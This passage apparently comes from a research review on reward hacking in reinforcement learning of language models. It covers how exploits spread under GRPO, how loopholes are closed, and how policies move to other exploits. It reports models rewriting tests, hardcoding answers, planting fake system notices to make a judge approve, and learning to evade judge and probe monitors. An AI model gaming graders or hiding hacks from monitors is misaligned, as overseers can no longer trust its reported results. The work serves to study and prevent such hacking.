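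The likely explanation is the value of each reward. In a group of eight outputs, let q be the share that earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is q. Each of the 8q rewarded outputs lies 1 − q above the average, and each of the 8(1 − q) others lies q below it. The squared differences add up to

8q(1 − q)² + 8(1 − q)q² = 8q(1 − q).

Dividing by 7, as is usual for a sample of eight, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation, √(8q(1 − q)/7). GRPO divides a rewarded output's lead of 1 − q by this figure, so its advantage is

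(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly 20% of all outputs on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. The advantage of an accepted output is 1.87 at q = 0.2 and 0.70 at q = 0.64, so an accepted exploit pushes the policy about 2.7 times as strongly on a hard problem. These figures are approximations based on averages, because no group of eight can have exactly 20% or 64% of its outputs accepted. A variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation would leave a gap of similar size, about 0.8 against 0.36.

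The two pools differ in where their problems came from as well as in difficulty, which is a possible confound. Lyu and colleagues did not train on pools drawn from a single source.

### Equal exposure can hide opposite prospects

Exposure counts only rewards, but an exploit that the judge rejects also affects training. A rejected output has a negative advantage of −√(7q/(8(1 − q))), which makes the exploit less probable. An exploit with acceptance rate a gains from a fraction a of its appearances and loses from the remaining 1 − a. On average, its advantage is proportional to

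(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

Lyu and colleagues gave each exploit an expected-advantage score, p(a − q₀)/√(q₀(1 − q₀)), where p is the propensity to use the exploit, a is the rate at which the judge accepts it, and q₀ is the average acceptance rate of the starting policy's outputs. The score is positive only if the judge accepts the exploit more often than it accepts the policy's outputs in general.

Consider two exploits. A has a propensity of 4% and an acceptance rate of 15%, and B has a propensity of 1% and an acceptance rate of 60%. Both products are 0.6%, so with 256 outputs per step each exploit has an exposure of about 1.5. But A appears ten times per step and collects almost nine rejections, whereas B appears two or three times and collects one. If the average acceptance rate is 20%, the scores are

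A: 0.04 × (0.15 − 0.20) / 0.4 = −0.005

B: 0.01 × (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.4 = +0.010.

Training should make A rarer and B more common. Anyone who matched these two loopholes by exposure, closed B and saw no move to A could wrongly conclude that the policy had no tendency to migrate. The scores also depend on how hard the problems are:

| Average acceptance rate | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
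| 5% | +0.018 | +0.025 |
| 20% | −0.005 | +0.010 |
| 64% | −0.041 | −0.001 |

On very hard problems, both exploits can grow. On problems as easy as those in the easy pool, neither can.

Both scores ranked the first exploit highest in all 12 main runs and all six two-family runs. In a secondary analysis across the core runs, the expected-advantage score had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure, mostly because it gave low ranks to the families that failed to spread on easy problems. In one of four further runs, in which the researchers blocked a family by rule, the exploit with the highest exposure stayed rare, and the judge accepted it only slightly more often than the average output.

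Average acceptance rates also don't always show how the judge's errors are distributed. A judge that accepts an exploit half the time may decide more or less at random on each output, or it may always accept the exploit on half the problems and never on the others. Once the policy uses the exploit constantly, the first judge still produces groups with mixed rewards, but the second gives every output in a group the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined 24,998 real groups of eight outputs and found that errors within a group depend on one another. Builders should therefore compare acceptance rates problem by problem as well as on average.

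### When the grader accepts every exploit

Program-based graders often accept close to 100% of the attempts at any exploit that the policy carries out correctly. Differences between loopholes then come mainly from the policy's propensity to attempt each one, which a small amount of training data can change.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) presents an environment based on a numbers game in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. A hidden check compares the answer with the original problem.

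Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B could both hack by rewriting the test or changing the target. The researchers fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the editable test, including the roughly 1.2% that were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, but after fine-tuning it hacked on 96% of problems, almost always by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B learned to hack without any fine-tuning and reached about 60%, always by changing the target.

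When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked at all, so the 1.2% of examples that contained hacks caused the hacking. It is less certain that they also determined which exploit the model used. They included rewritten tests, which is consistent with that explanation, but the two models compared differ in size as well as in training.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples, comparing 5%, 10% and 20% in three small models. Hacking started latest at 5% in all three. In Qwen2.5-3B, the hacking rate levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at 45% or more with the larger ones, whereas in Llama 3.2 3B it eventually reached about 80% at every share. A difference in starting propensity can therefore change only when hacking starts in one model, but also change the final hacking rate in another.

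Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) isolates propensity more cleanly. The company had Llama 3.2 1B write stories about an ancient forest. In each run, stories earned extra reward if they contained a different word that the prompt never mentioned. A program detected the word, so the acceptance rate was always 100%, and the runs differed only in how often the model used the word at the start.

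| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Rarer words took longer to spread, in the order that exposure would predict. The timing formula does not carry over, though, since "forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" but spread only four times as fast. The learning rate was a hundred times higher than in the experiments with judges, and the threshold was half of all outputs instead of a rise of five points. The lowest frequencies are also uncertain. All six percentages are consistent with counts out of 640 stories, and if that was the sample, "Tuesday" had appeared only once.

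Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to be learned, because "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories by step 100 and was still becoming more common. This is a warning for developers who train for a long time, but in a closure experiment with a fixed number of steps, an exploit that takes longer than the run to learn is effectively absent.

### Payoffs that compete with honest work

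A second set of runs at Prime Intellect kept the same exploit, the hidden word "silver", with the same propensity, and varied the visible task, which was to write a short text that obeyed rules about length, punctuation and vocabulary. When the model got credit only for obeying every rule, which it almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half the outputs by step 38. When the only rule was one that the model always obeyed, "silver" reached that level at step 47. When the model got partial credit for each rule, and so could improve gradually, "silver" reached it at step 58, or at step 77 in a version with seven rules.

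The result for easy tasks differs from the experiments with judges, where exploits failed to spread on easy problems, because the two kinds of exploit are rewarded differently. "Silver" adds a bonus to the reward for the visible task. When every output earns full marks for the task, only the bonus distinguishes them, so training concentrates on it. In the experiments with judges, a worthless answer to a mathematics problem replaces the honest answer and earns the same single point, so it has little advantage when most honest answers already succeed. A loophole that adds a bonus is therefore hard to compare with one that substitutes for the task.

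The size of a bonus also matters, but more for some exploits than for others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present the CHERRL environment, in which one judge model scores the quality of an answer and another adds a bonus if it finds a particular feature. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). In each run, the bonus rewarded either certain words, a warm tone, self-praise or a rigid format.

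The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. The exceptions were a warm tone on instruction tasks and a rigid format on medical questions, features that the researchers suspect were too rare. For the six exploited biases, they used an odds ratio to measure how strongly the feature was associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

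| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |

On each task, the features that correlated with success came first. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers makes these features more common before the policy begins to exploit the bonus. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only six runs and they did not separate this effect from that of each feature's starting frequency.

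It has some support from theory. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, model training as smooth improvement against a fixed grader that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. For correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a change of the model's weights most increases the (log) probability of each. If h is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, this share grows when

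(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The left-hand term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. The other term is never negative and grows with h, so an exploit that already makes up much of the accepted output influences the update more. Two exploits with the same propensity and acceptance rate could therefore still differ if honest training promotes one and suppresses the other.

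CHERRL also shows that some exploits are harder to carry out, and that a larger payoff does not make up for the difficulty. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature directly, it produced the required words every time but the rigid format only 66% of the time. Once hacking began, the other features spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps, while the format spread much more slowly. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of word-based hacking on the medical questions from step 133 to step 70, but moved the start of format hacking only from step 316 to step 262. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the bonus.

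### What has to match

Propensity and acceptance rate should be multiplied only for exploits in the same kind of run. In Deng and colleagues' runs, a policy that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its outputs were hacks. The learning rate also shifted that point, and it tended to come earlier with more outputs per problem or with problems ordered from easy to hard. The loopholes in a matched set therefore need to share one environment and one training recipe.

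In that recipe, the builder equalises the expected-advantage score, which must be positive for every loophole meant to be a real alternative. Changing the seeding dose adjusts the score. Suppose exploit B has a propensity of 1% and an acceptance rate of 60%, and the average acceptance rate is 20%. An exploit accepted 40% of the time then needs a propensity of 2% to match B. Matching by exposure would give 1.5%, which is too low. No seeding dose can make exploit A's score positive, because its acceptance rate of 15% is below the average. The builder would have to make the grader accept A more often or switch to harder problems, which lower the average acceptance rate. If the average fell to 5%, A would match B at a propensity of 5.5%.

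Doses are only a rough way to set propensities. In the two-family runs of Lyu and colleagues, a dose of 2% produced propensities between 1.9% and 2.6%, while a dose of 1% produced 0.4% to 0.7%. Builders therefore have to measure the fine-tuned policy's propensities and, if necessary, adjust the dose and fine-tune again. They should also ask the model directly for each exploit, as in CHERRL, to check that it can carry out all of them about equally well.

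The score has limited use for comparing exploits with honest work. The untrained policy solved 16.6% of the hard problems, and judges accept nearly all correct answers. If honest solutions counted as another pattern, they would score about 0.33, more than thirty times the score of exploit B. Yet the policy learned an exploit in over half the seeded runs on hard problems. This is probably because "{" is the same output on every problem, so each reward for it raises its probability on all of them, whereas solving one problem helps only a little with the next.

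The spread of hacking from one problem to others may also explain why hardcoding, though rare at first, came to dominate in Deng and colleagues' runs. Their simulator estimates how strongly a rewarded hack on one problem encourages hacking on others, and this effect varied by problem. An exploit that works unchanged on every problem is therefore not comparable to one that the policy must work out anew each time, even if their scores are equal.

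None of these experiments matched several loopholes in this way. Lyu and colleagues made exposures unequal so that they could tell the predictions apart, and CHERRL and the keyword runs rewarded one exploit at a time. A match made before training would hold only at the starting checkpoint, because as one exploit spreads, the average acceptance rate rises and the other exploits may disappear from the outputs. Researchers who close a loophole in the middle of a run therefore need to measure the remaining ones again at that point.

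## How is one loophole closed, and how is a move to another measured?

Researchers who have matched several loopholes can close one by repairing the grader or by adding a rule that rejects one kind of output. Developers also counter exploits by penalizing outputs that a monitor flags, dropping flagged outputs from the update, or forbidding the exploit in the prompt. Each method gives the policy a different training signal.

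In an invented example, a GRPO group of eight outputs for the median task has one correct function, three that hardcode the answers and four failed attempts. A success earns 1 and a failure 0. The table gives the advantage of each kind of output if the monitor catches all three exploits. In the last row, the average and spread come from the five remaining outputs.

| Treatment of hardcoding | Correct function | Hardcoded answers | Failed attempt |
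|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only a prohibition in the prompt | +0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| Repaired grader or rejection rule | +2.47 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Penalty equal to the reward | +2.47 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Penalty twice the reward | +1.77 | −1.06 | +0.35 |
| Dropped from the update | +1.79 | no effect | −0.45 |

A penalty equal to the reward has the same effect as a repair, because the exploit then earns as much as a failed attempt. A larger penalty makes hardcoding worse than failing, so training also favours failed attempts a little. Dropping the exploits stops training from reinforcing them but doesn't discourage them.

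None of these methods specifically favours correct functions. If the only output that still earns reward does so by editing the test file, it gets the same +2.47 as a correct function would. If no output in the group earns reward after a repair, the group gives no training signal.

### Repairing the grader or rejecting a pattern

A repair removes the flaw, so it stops every exploit that depends on the flaw, including variants nobody has seen. This can be a drawback in a closure experiment, because the repair may also close other loopholes with the same cause.

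A rejection rule is narrower. In the four runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked a family of worthless answers, a detector rejected that family and the judge still decided on everything else, so the other 13 families kept their acceptance rates. The policy can learn from such a rule only that outputs matching it earn nothing, which is why the rule must also cover close variants. Their detector for "{", for example, covers any answer made up mainly of punctuation or symbols.

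A rule that matches only an exploit's wording can be evaded by rewording the exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* describes 100 iterations of training in five simulated settings, with new constraints repeatedly added to target the loopholes that models had found. In the pharmaceutical patent and credit card settings, later outputs adapted to the wording of the constraints but kept the same exploit. A detector that counted the reworded version as a new exploit would wrongly record a move to another loophole.

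### Checking a repair by running the exploit

A test added to close a loophole can look sound and still be faulty. A useful test accepts the reference solution and rejects the exploit. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write new tests for SWE-bench Verified tasks whose graders accepted wrong fixes. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 rejected it, for reasons such as a wrong import path.

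A judge model then assessed whether each test would block its exploit. Over four versions of the procedure, it gave 92 positive verdicts. Running the tests showed whether 61 of these were correct, and 30 were wrong. In 14 of the wrong cases the test rejected the reference solution, and in the other 16 it accepted both the reference solution and the exploit. In the version that did not first run each test on the reference solution, the judge reported seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Eight tasks are a small sample, and all the models came from one family, but the errors are frequent enough to rule out relying on such a judge alone.

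Either kind of error in the new test would spoil a closure experiment. If the test still accepts the exploit, continued hacking looks like a habit that persists without reward, when it is in fact still rewarded. If the test rejects correct work, the policy loses reward for doing the task, which could itself lead it to another exploit.

Researchers also need to store the exact exploit and rerun it. A bug in Rajan's pipeline replaced 19 of 20 exploit texts with different ones without raising an error. Another piece of code applied only the parts of a patch that fit, then ran the tests, also without raising an error.

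Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, build such checks into training. When a monitor flags a rewarded output, a language model proposes a patch to the environment. The patch takes effect only if it passes three checks:

- The task description, function signatures and existing tests remain intact.
- The stored exploit fails when the program reruns it.
- The reference solution and earlier solutions that raised no alarm still pass.

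These checks also protect against false alarms. If the monitor flags a correct solution, a patch would have to reject that solution while accepting equivalent ones, so the patch should fail one of the checks. An experiment with several loopholes also needs the check described earlier, that the other planted exploits still earn reward.

### Penalizing or dropping flagged outputs

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared penalizing flagged outputs with dropping them, which they call screening. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps on LeetCode problems. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and a program could replace that function by defining its own under the same name. Without intervention, the model learned to do this in every run, and the trained models hacked on about 79% of test problems. They ran each intervention three times.

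With a monitor that used the true labels, models hacked on about 0% of test problems after penalties and 0.9% after screening. Both sets of models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that screening was slightly weaker because programs that tried to replace the tests, but did not meet the definition of a hack, stayed in the update. These programs became more common.

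Imperfect monitors widened the gap. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. With a judge model as the monitor, models learned to hack in two of the three screening runs. However, at equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. When a monitor wrongly flags an honest solution, screening only discards it, whereas a penalty trains the policy to avoid it.

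The ICLR 2026 version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds a medical chat environment that gives partial reward for sycophantic answers. Its best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

A larger follow-up by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, had less encouraging results. They ran each setting ten times and trained for 400 steps on the coding problems. They used two kinds of monitor, a judge model and a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations). With a simple penalty, the policy still learned to hack in most runs under either monitor.

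This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which a probe-based penalty prevented hacking in all three runs. The probes' training data may explain much of the difference. The earlier probe was trained on hacks of the same kind, while the standard probe in the follow-up was trained on other datasets. When the researchers trained a probe on hacks from this environment, it suppressed hacking again.

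The policies had learned to get past the monitors. Placing an explanation after the code made the judge less accurate, and policies did this in 5% of hacks in unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with a judge. When penalized by a probe, the policy first used hacks that the probe already missed, and later its internal activations shifted so that the probe missed more hacks. Screening prevented this shift, but the policy still used hacks that the probe already missed. Screening did not help with judges.

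A penalty also has to be large enough to make up for the exploits the monitor misses. In this environment, a passing solution earns 3 points, valid code earns another 0.5, and the standard penalty is 3. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.5 nine times in ten and 3.5 otherwise, or 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average for a policy that solves 35% of the problems. By the same arithmetic, an honest attempt earns 0.2 + 3s on average at a solve rate of s, so hacking earns more when the policy solves fewer than 20% of the problems.

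Lu and colleagues compared penalties, screening and repair using the same monitor, which examines a program's edits and behaviour but ignores its explanations. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples that included hacks, then trained it for 160 steps on 256 code repositories with eight kinds of loophole. The table also includes a penalty from a judge model that read the policy's full output.

| Method | Hacks among training outputs | New problems solved in at least one of eight attempts |
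|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty, judge reads full output | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, shared monitor | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Flagged outputs dropped | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Flagged tasks removed | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Grader repaired | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Grader repaired, fix copied to similar repositories | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The choice of monitor affected hacking far more than the choice between penalty, dropping and repair. The judge that read the full output caught fewer than 1% of hacks after step 67. Removing whole tasks failed because 251 of the 256 tasks were gone by step 55. It is less certain that repair led to more solved problems, because most conditions had only one of the study's 20 runs, and the significance tests reflect variation between problems rather than between runs.

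A penalty can substitute for closing a loophole only if the monitor flags that loophole and no other, and the policy can't learn to evade the monitor. Otherwise, whatever the monitor misses becomes another loophole. The monitor can't measure the outcome either, because it doesn't count disguised exploits. Measuring with a different judge is not a safe solution. Wong and colleagues examined three runs in which the training judge's accuracy had dropped by 43%, and found that the accuracy of three judges not used in training had also dropped, by 30% to 34%.

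### Forbidding the exploit in the prompt

Telling the model not to use an exploit doesn't close the loophole, because the exploit still earns full reward. The instruction can make the model less likely to try the exploit, perhaps so much less that it never appears in training. But whenever an output breaks the instruction and earns reward, GRPO reinforces it, and the policy learns to disregard the instruction. This fits the results of Golechha and colleagues, whose models mostly learned to hack despite being asked not to.

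Outside training, forbidding hacking in the prompt reduces it somewhat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compares prompts that only give the rules of a game, prompts that also tell the agent to follow the rules, and prompts that forbid hacking. Every model hacked less with each successive type of prompt, but hack rates did not fall to zero. Once a policy has learned an exploit, forbidding hacking may not reduce it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a policy that hacked on 49.8% of coding tasks under its training prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that forbade hacking.

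Khalifa and colleagues tested changing the prompt and penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning, using a Qwen2.5-7B model whose fine-tuning data had included hacks. Both methods held the hacking rate below 20%. Changing the prompt worked faster, but only the penalties preserved performance on the real task. A drop in hacking after a prompt change therefore doesn't show that the policy is now solving the task as intended.

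### Closing from the start or in the middle of a run

In closure from the start, researchers close one loophole and retrain from the original checkpoint. This shows which exploit, if any, a fresh policy finds when that loophole earns no reward. Lyu and colleagues used this method in their blocked runs. Each repeated an earlier run with the same starting policy, judge and random seed, but with the blocking rule applied throughout.

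In mid-run closure, researchers close the loophole after the policy has learned to exploit it. This shows what the policy does next, and is closer to what happens when a developer patches a flaw during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) did this with the three pytest exploits by changing the reward partway through training a 14-billion-parameter coding model.

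The two designs can give different answers because training changes how likely the policy is to try each exploit. Suppose test editing made up 1% of outputs at the start but only 0.01% after hardcoding became dominant. With 256 outputs per step, a fresh policy would edit the tests two or three times per step, and the practised one about once every 39 steps. If the practised policy shows no migration to test editing within 30 steps, it may not have produced a test edit yet. Learning to hardcode could instead make the policy more likely to attack graders in general, in which case it would find the next exploit sooner than a fresh policy.

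An experiment that closes a loophole mid-run should branch from one saved checkpoint. Researchers copy the policy at, say, step 150 and measure its propensity to exploit each loophole. They then close one loophole for one copy, leave it open for the other, and train both for the same number of further steps. Comparing the policy only with its own behaviour before the closure would mix the effect of the closure with changes that further training would have caused anyway.

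### Control runs and unprompted takeovers

One exploit can replace another even when no loophole has been closed. Comparison with the copy that has every loophole open keeps researchers from mistaking this for migration. Lyu and colleagues saw such takeovers in three of the four two-family runs in which the first exploit to spread had the lower acceptance rate. In those three runs, the other exploit began to spread 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, and had replaced it by step 300.

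In the fastest case, "{" began rising sharply at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50. If someone had closed the loophole for "{" at step 45, the rise of "Thought process:" would have looked exactly like migration.

This happens because an exploit gains only while its acceptance rate, a, exceeds the group's average, q. The judge in that run accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time, compared with about 22% of the starting policy's outputs. At first both exploits were well above average, and "{" spread first because it was more frequent. Once "{" fills the group, q rises to about 0.69. The margin a − q is then close to zero for "{" but still about 0.17 for "Thought process:", so only "Thought process:" can gain.

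The policy must also still produce the other exploit. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing the exploit with the higher acceptance rate, and the first exploit was not replaced. Takeovers also occurred in two of the main runs and one of the blocked runs, and in all six cases the later exploit had the higher acceptance rate. If a program accepted every exploit every time, this mechanism would not produce takeovers, because all exploits would have the same acceptance rate. Differences in how reliably the policy carries out each exploit might still produce them.

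Another control closes all the planted loopholes. It measures how well the policy can learn the task when only honest work should earn reward. If the policy still fails almost every problem, then a lack of migration in a run with one loophole closed is weak evidence of a preference for honest work. This control also reveals unplanted exploits, since any output that earns reward but fails the gold check must have used one. *Steering RL Training* used a control of this kind for a single loophole, with baseline models trained without it.

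A placebo closure shuts a loophole that the policy does not use. It should make little difference, so a large change points to a side effect of the closure or to ordinary variation between runs. Two of the four blocked runs by Lyu and colleagues come close to being placebos. These runs blocked the family with the highest acceptance rate, which had not been the first to spread in the original run, and the same exploit as before spread first. They were not perfect placebos, because a family that never spreads can still collect a few rewards early on.

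Every arm needs several random seeds. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs either suppressed hacking or ended with 40% to 60% hacking, so a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

### Measuring the move

The basic measure is how often the policy uses each loophole over time, which Lyu and colleagues tracked by counting rewarded exploits. After closing a loophole, researchers should also count unrewarded attempts, because the policy may keep trying the exploit for some time.

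Researchers can measure the time to the next exploit using the threshold that Lyu and colleagues set for the start of exploitation, a lasting rise of five percentage points. In a closure experiment, this time runs from the step at which the loophole was closed, or from step 0 if it was closed from the start. Runs without a new exploit should stay in the analysis, with their time recorded as "longer than the run lasted", because leaving them out would make migration look faster than it is.

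Gold-check accuracy is the share of outputs that actually do the task. *Steering RL Training* measured it on problems without the loophole, which separates the policy's ability from its behavior when an exploit is available. Researchers studying migration need to measure it both with the remaining loopholes open, to see whether honest work replaced the closed exploit, and with all loopholes closed, to see how much ability the policy has kept.

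The displaced share combines these counts into one number. Unlike the other measures, it does not come from a published study and serves here as an illustration. Let u(j) be the use of loophole j without any closure, and u(j | i) its use with loophole i closed, both measured at the same training step. The displaced share for loophole i is the total change in the use of the other loopholes divided by the fall in the use of i:

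D(i) = Σ [u(j | i) − u(j)] / [u(i) − u(i | i)], summed over every j other than i.

Suppose that loopholes A, B and C account for 42%, 6% and 3% of outputs when none is closed. Closing A changes these shares to 0%, 28% and 6%. B gains 22 points and C gains 3, so 25 of A's 42 points have moved to other loopholes, a displaced share of about 60%. The table extends this example, with one row for each closed loophole and the two controls for comparison. All the numbers are invented, and each output falls into exactly one category.

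| Loophole closed | A | B | C | Correct | Failed | Points moved | Displaced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 6% | 3% | 30% | 19% | | |
| A | 0% | 28% | 6% | 38% | 28% | 25 of 42 | 60% |
| B | 45% | 0% | 4% | 31% | 20% | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| C | 43% | 6% | 0% | 31% | 20% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 45% | | |

The gold check shows that the other 17 of A's points went to correct answers, which rose by 8 points, and failed attempts, which rose by 9. With only A closed, the policy solved 38% of the problems. This was well below what it could do, since the same policy learned to solve 55% with every loophole closed.

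B has the highest displaced share, but that figure depends on a rise in A of only 3 points, from 42% to 45%. If each percentage comes from 200 outputs, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the rise could easily be noise. B's rise from 6% to 28% is about six times its standard error. Researchers should therefore report the change in percentage points as well as the share, and omit the share for loopholes that the policy hardly used.

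The displaced share can also exceed 100% if the remaining exploits replace honest work, or fall below zero if their use declines. If outputs can use two exploits at once, the categories overlap, and researchers have to regrade them before calculating the share.

An average over several runs can also mislead. If half the runs move entirely to B and the other half turn entirely to the task, the average displaced share is 50%, even though each run's share is either 100% or 0%. Each run therefore needs its own row before the runs are averaged.

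## What have agents done when a loophole was closed?

In the few training experiments that closed some loopholes and left others open, the policy usually went on to exploit one that was still open. The most direct evidence comes from four runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and one branching experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model. Similar episodes have occurred in larger training runs, but those runs had no controls. In a few other cases, exploitation largely stopped after a fix.

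### One exploit blocked from the start

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one family of worthless answers. They chose runs where, with the rule in place, exposure (propensity times acceptance rate) predicted a different first exploit than acceptance rate alone did. They recorded the predictions before training.

In two of the runs, blocking the family that the judge accepted most often did not change the first exploit. In the other two, the rule blocked the exploit that had originally come first, and a different one spread instead. The new exploit reached the threshold for exploitation 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other, a delay of only one or two evaluations in a run of 300 steps.

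Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. In those three, exploitation began at steps 60, 80 and 50, compared with predicted steps of 55, 61 and 66. Propensity alone predicted the first exploit correctly in two runs, and acceptance rate alone in none.

The wrong prediction came from a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the judge. With the original exploit blocked, the exploit with the highest exposure was a fake system notice telling the judge to approve the answer. The judge accepted outputs with this notice 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the starting policy's outputs in general, so the notice had almost no advantage and stayed rare.

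The exploit that spread instead was a claim that an advanced algorithm had confirmed the answer. It ranked third by exposure, but the judge accepted it about 61% of the time. The expected-advantage score didn't predict this result either. It ranked the claim that theorems prove the answer first and the algorithm claim second. Their exposures were nearly equal, at 2.15 and 2.04, so chance may have decided which one spread.

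All four runs began with the closure already in place. Each started from the original checkpoint or a close copy that the researchers rebuilt with the same recipe, so no policy lost an exploit it had already learned.

The starting policies also had many other seeded exploits to switch to, and takeovers occurred even when nothing was blocked. Both takeovers in the main runs involved judges whose original exploit the researchers later blocked. A new exploit that spreads after a loophole is closed might therefore have spread eventually anyway.

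### Two of three loopholes closed mid-run

Beigi and colleagues tested a policy that had already learned to hack. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming-contest problems while all three pytest exploits worked. An output counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests but less than 10% on the complete ones. By about step 180, 40% of outputs were hacks.

The researchers then copied the policy several times and continued training each copy with a different reward. For three of the copies, they patched two exploits and left the third open, without telling the policy.

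| Exploit left open | Share of outputs using it 60 steps later |
|---|---|
| Object that equals anything | 61% |
| Settings file | 54% |
| Early exit | 49% |

The open exploit accounted for 85% to 91% of hacks in its branch. Total hacking was therefore about 54% to 72% of outputs, higher than when the researchers applied the patches. In the remaining hacks, the policy could have been still trying patched exploits or using flaws that nobody had planted.

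Beigi and colleagues don't report how common each exploit was at step 180. A policy that already relied on the settings file would not have to switch exploits when the other two stopped working. The totals largely resolve this concern. All hacks together made up 40% of outputs at step 180, so each of the three exploits must have grown in its own branch. When every loophole stayed open, hacking levelled off near 65% in total. If each hack used one exploit, at most one of the three could have reached 49% in that run, so at least two of the three branches show migration.

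In another branch, the researchers replaced the flawed tests with the complete ones. Hacks fell from 40% to 6% of outputs within 20 steps, and later to 3%, while fully correct solutions rose towards 49%. The policy could therefore quickly learn to solve about half the problems without exploits, but when a single exploit still earned reward, it mostly used that exploit.

This is strong evidence that a practised policy can change exploits, but it comes from one model, and Beigi and colleagues don't say how many times they ran each branch. They also left only one planted exploit open at a time, so the experiment can't show which of several alternatives a policy would choose. They didn't match the three exploits in difficulty either. As of December 2026, no published study has closed one of several matched loopholes mid-run while leaving the others open.

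### A new patch after every exploit

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* simulates repeated patching in SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems covering subjects such as airline fares, bankruptcy and drug patents. The researchers built 32 of them from real regulations by removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 have planted loopholes, and the last 20 are the same cases retold in invented worlds.

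Training proceeds in rounds. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the scoring scheme and all the patches from earlier rounds, then writes a plan in ordinary language. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into specific actions, works out their consequences and calculates a score. After each round, the system writes a patch against every successful exploit and adds it to the policy's next prompt.

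A plan that violates a patch earns no points. A valid plan earns 0.5 points, or 1 point if its score beats the best so far. It also earns up to 1 more point depending on its rank among the valid plans in its group, so the maximum is 2 points. Training uses the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards.

This setup encourages migration more than ordinary training does, because the prompt identifies which exploits no longer work and the reward favours plans that beat the previous record.

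Some of the moves were clearly to new loopholes. In the drug-patent system, the patches targeted three different schemes, and a patch against one leaves the others available. The first patch stopped companies from repeatedly obtaining 30-month delays to the approval of a competing generic drug, a loophole that the US Congress closed in 2003. The next patches restricted paying competitors to stay out of the market, a practice that a 2013 Supreme Court ruling opened to antitrust challenge. Later patches limited the extra protection that companies gain by reformulating a drug, which Congress has so far only considered restricting.

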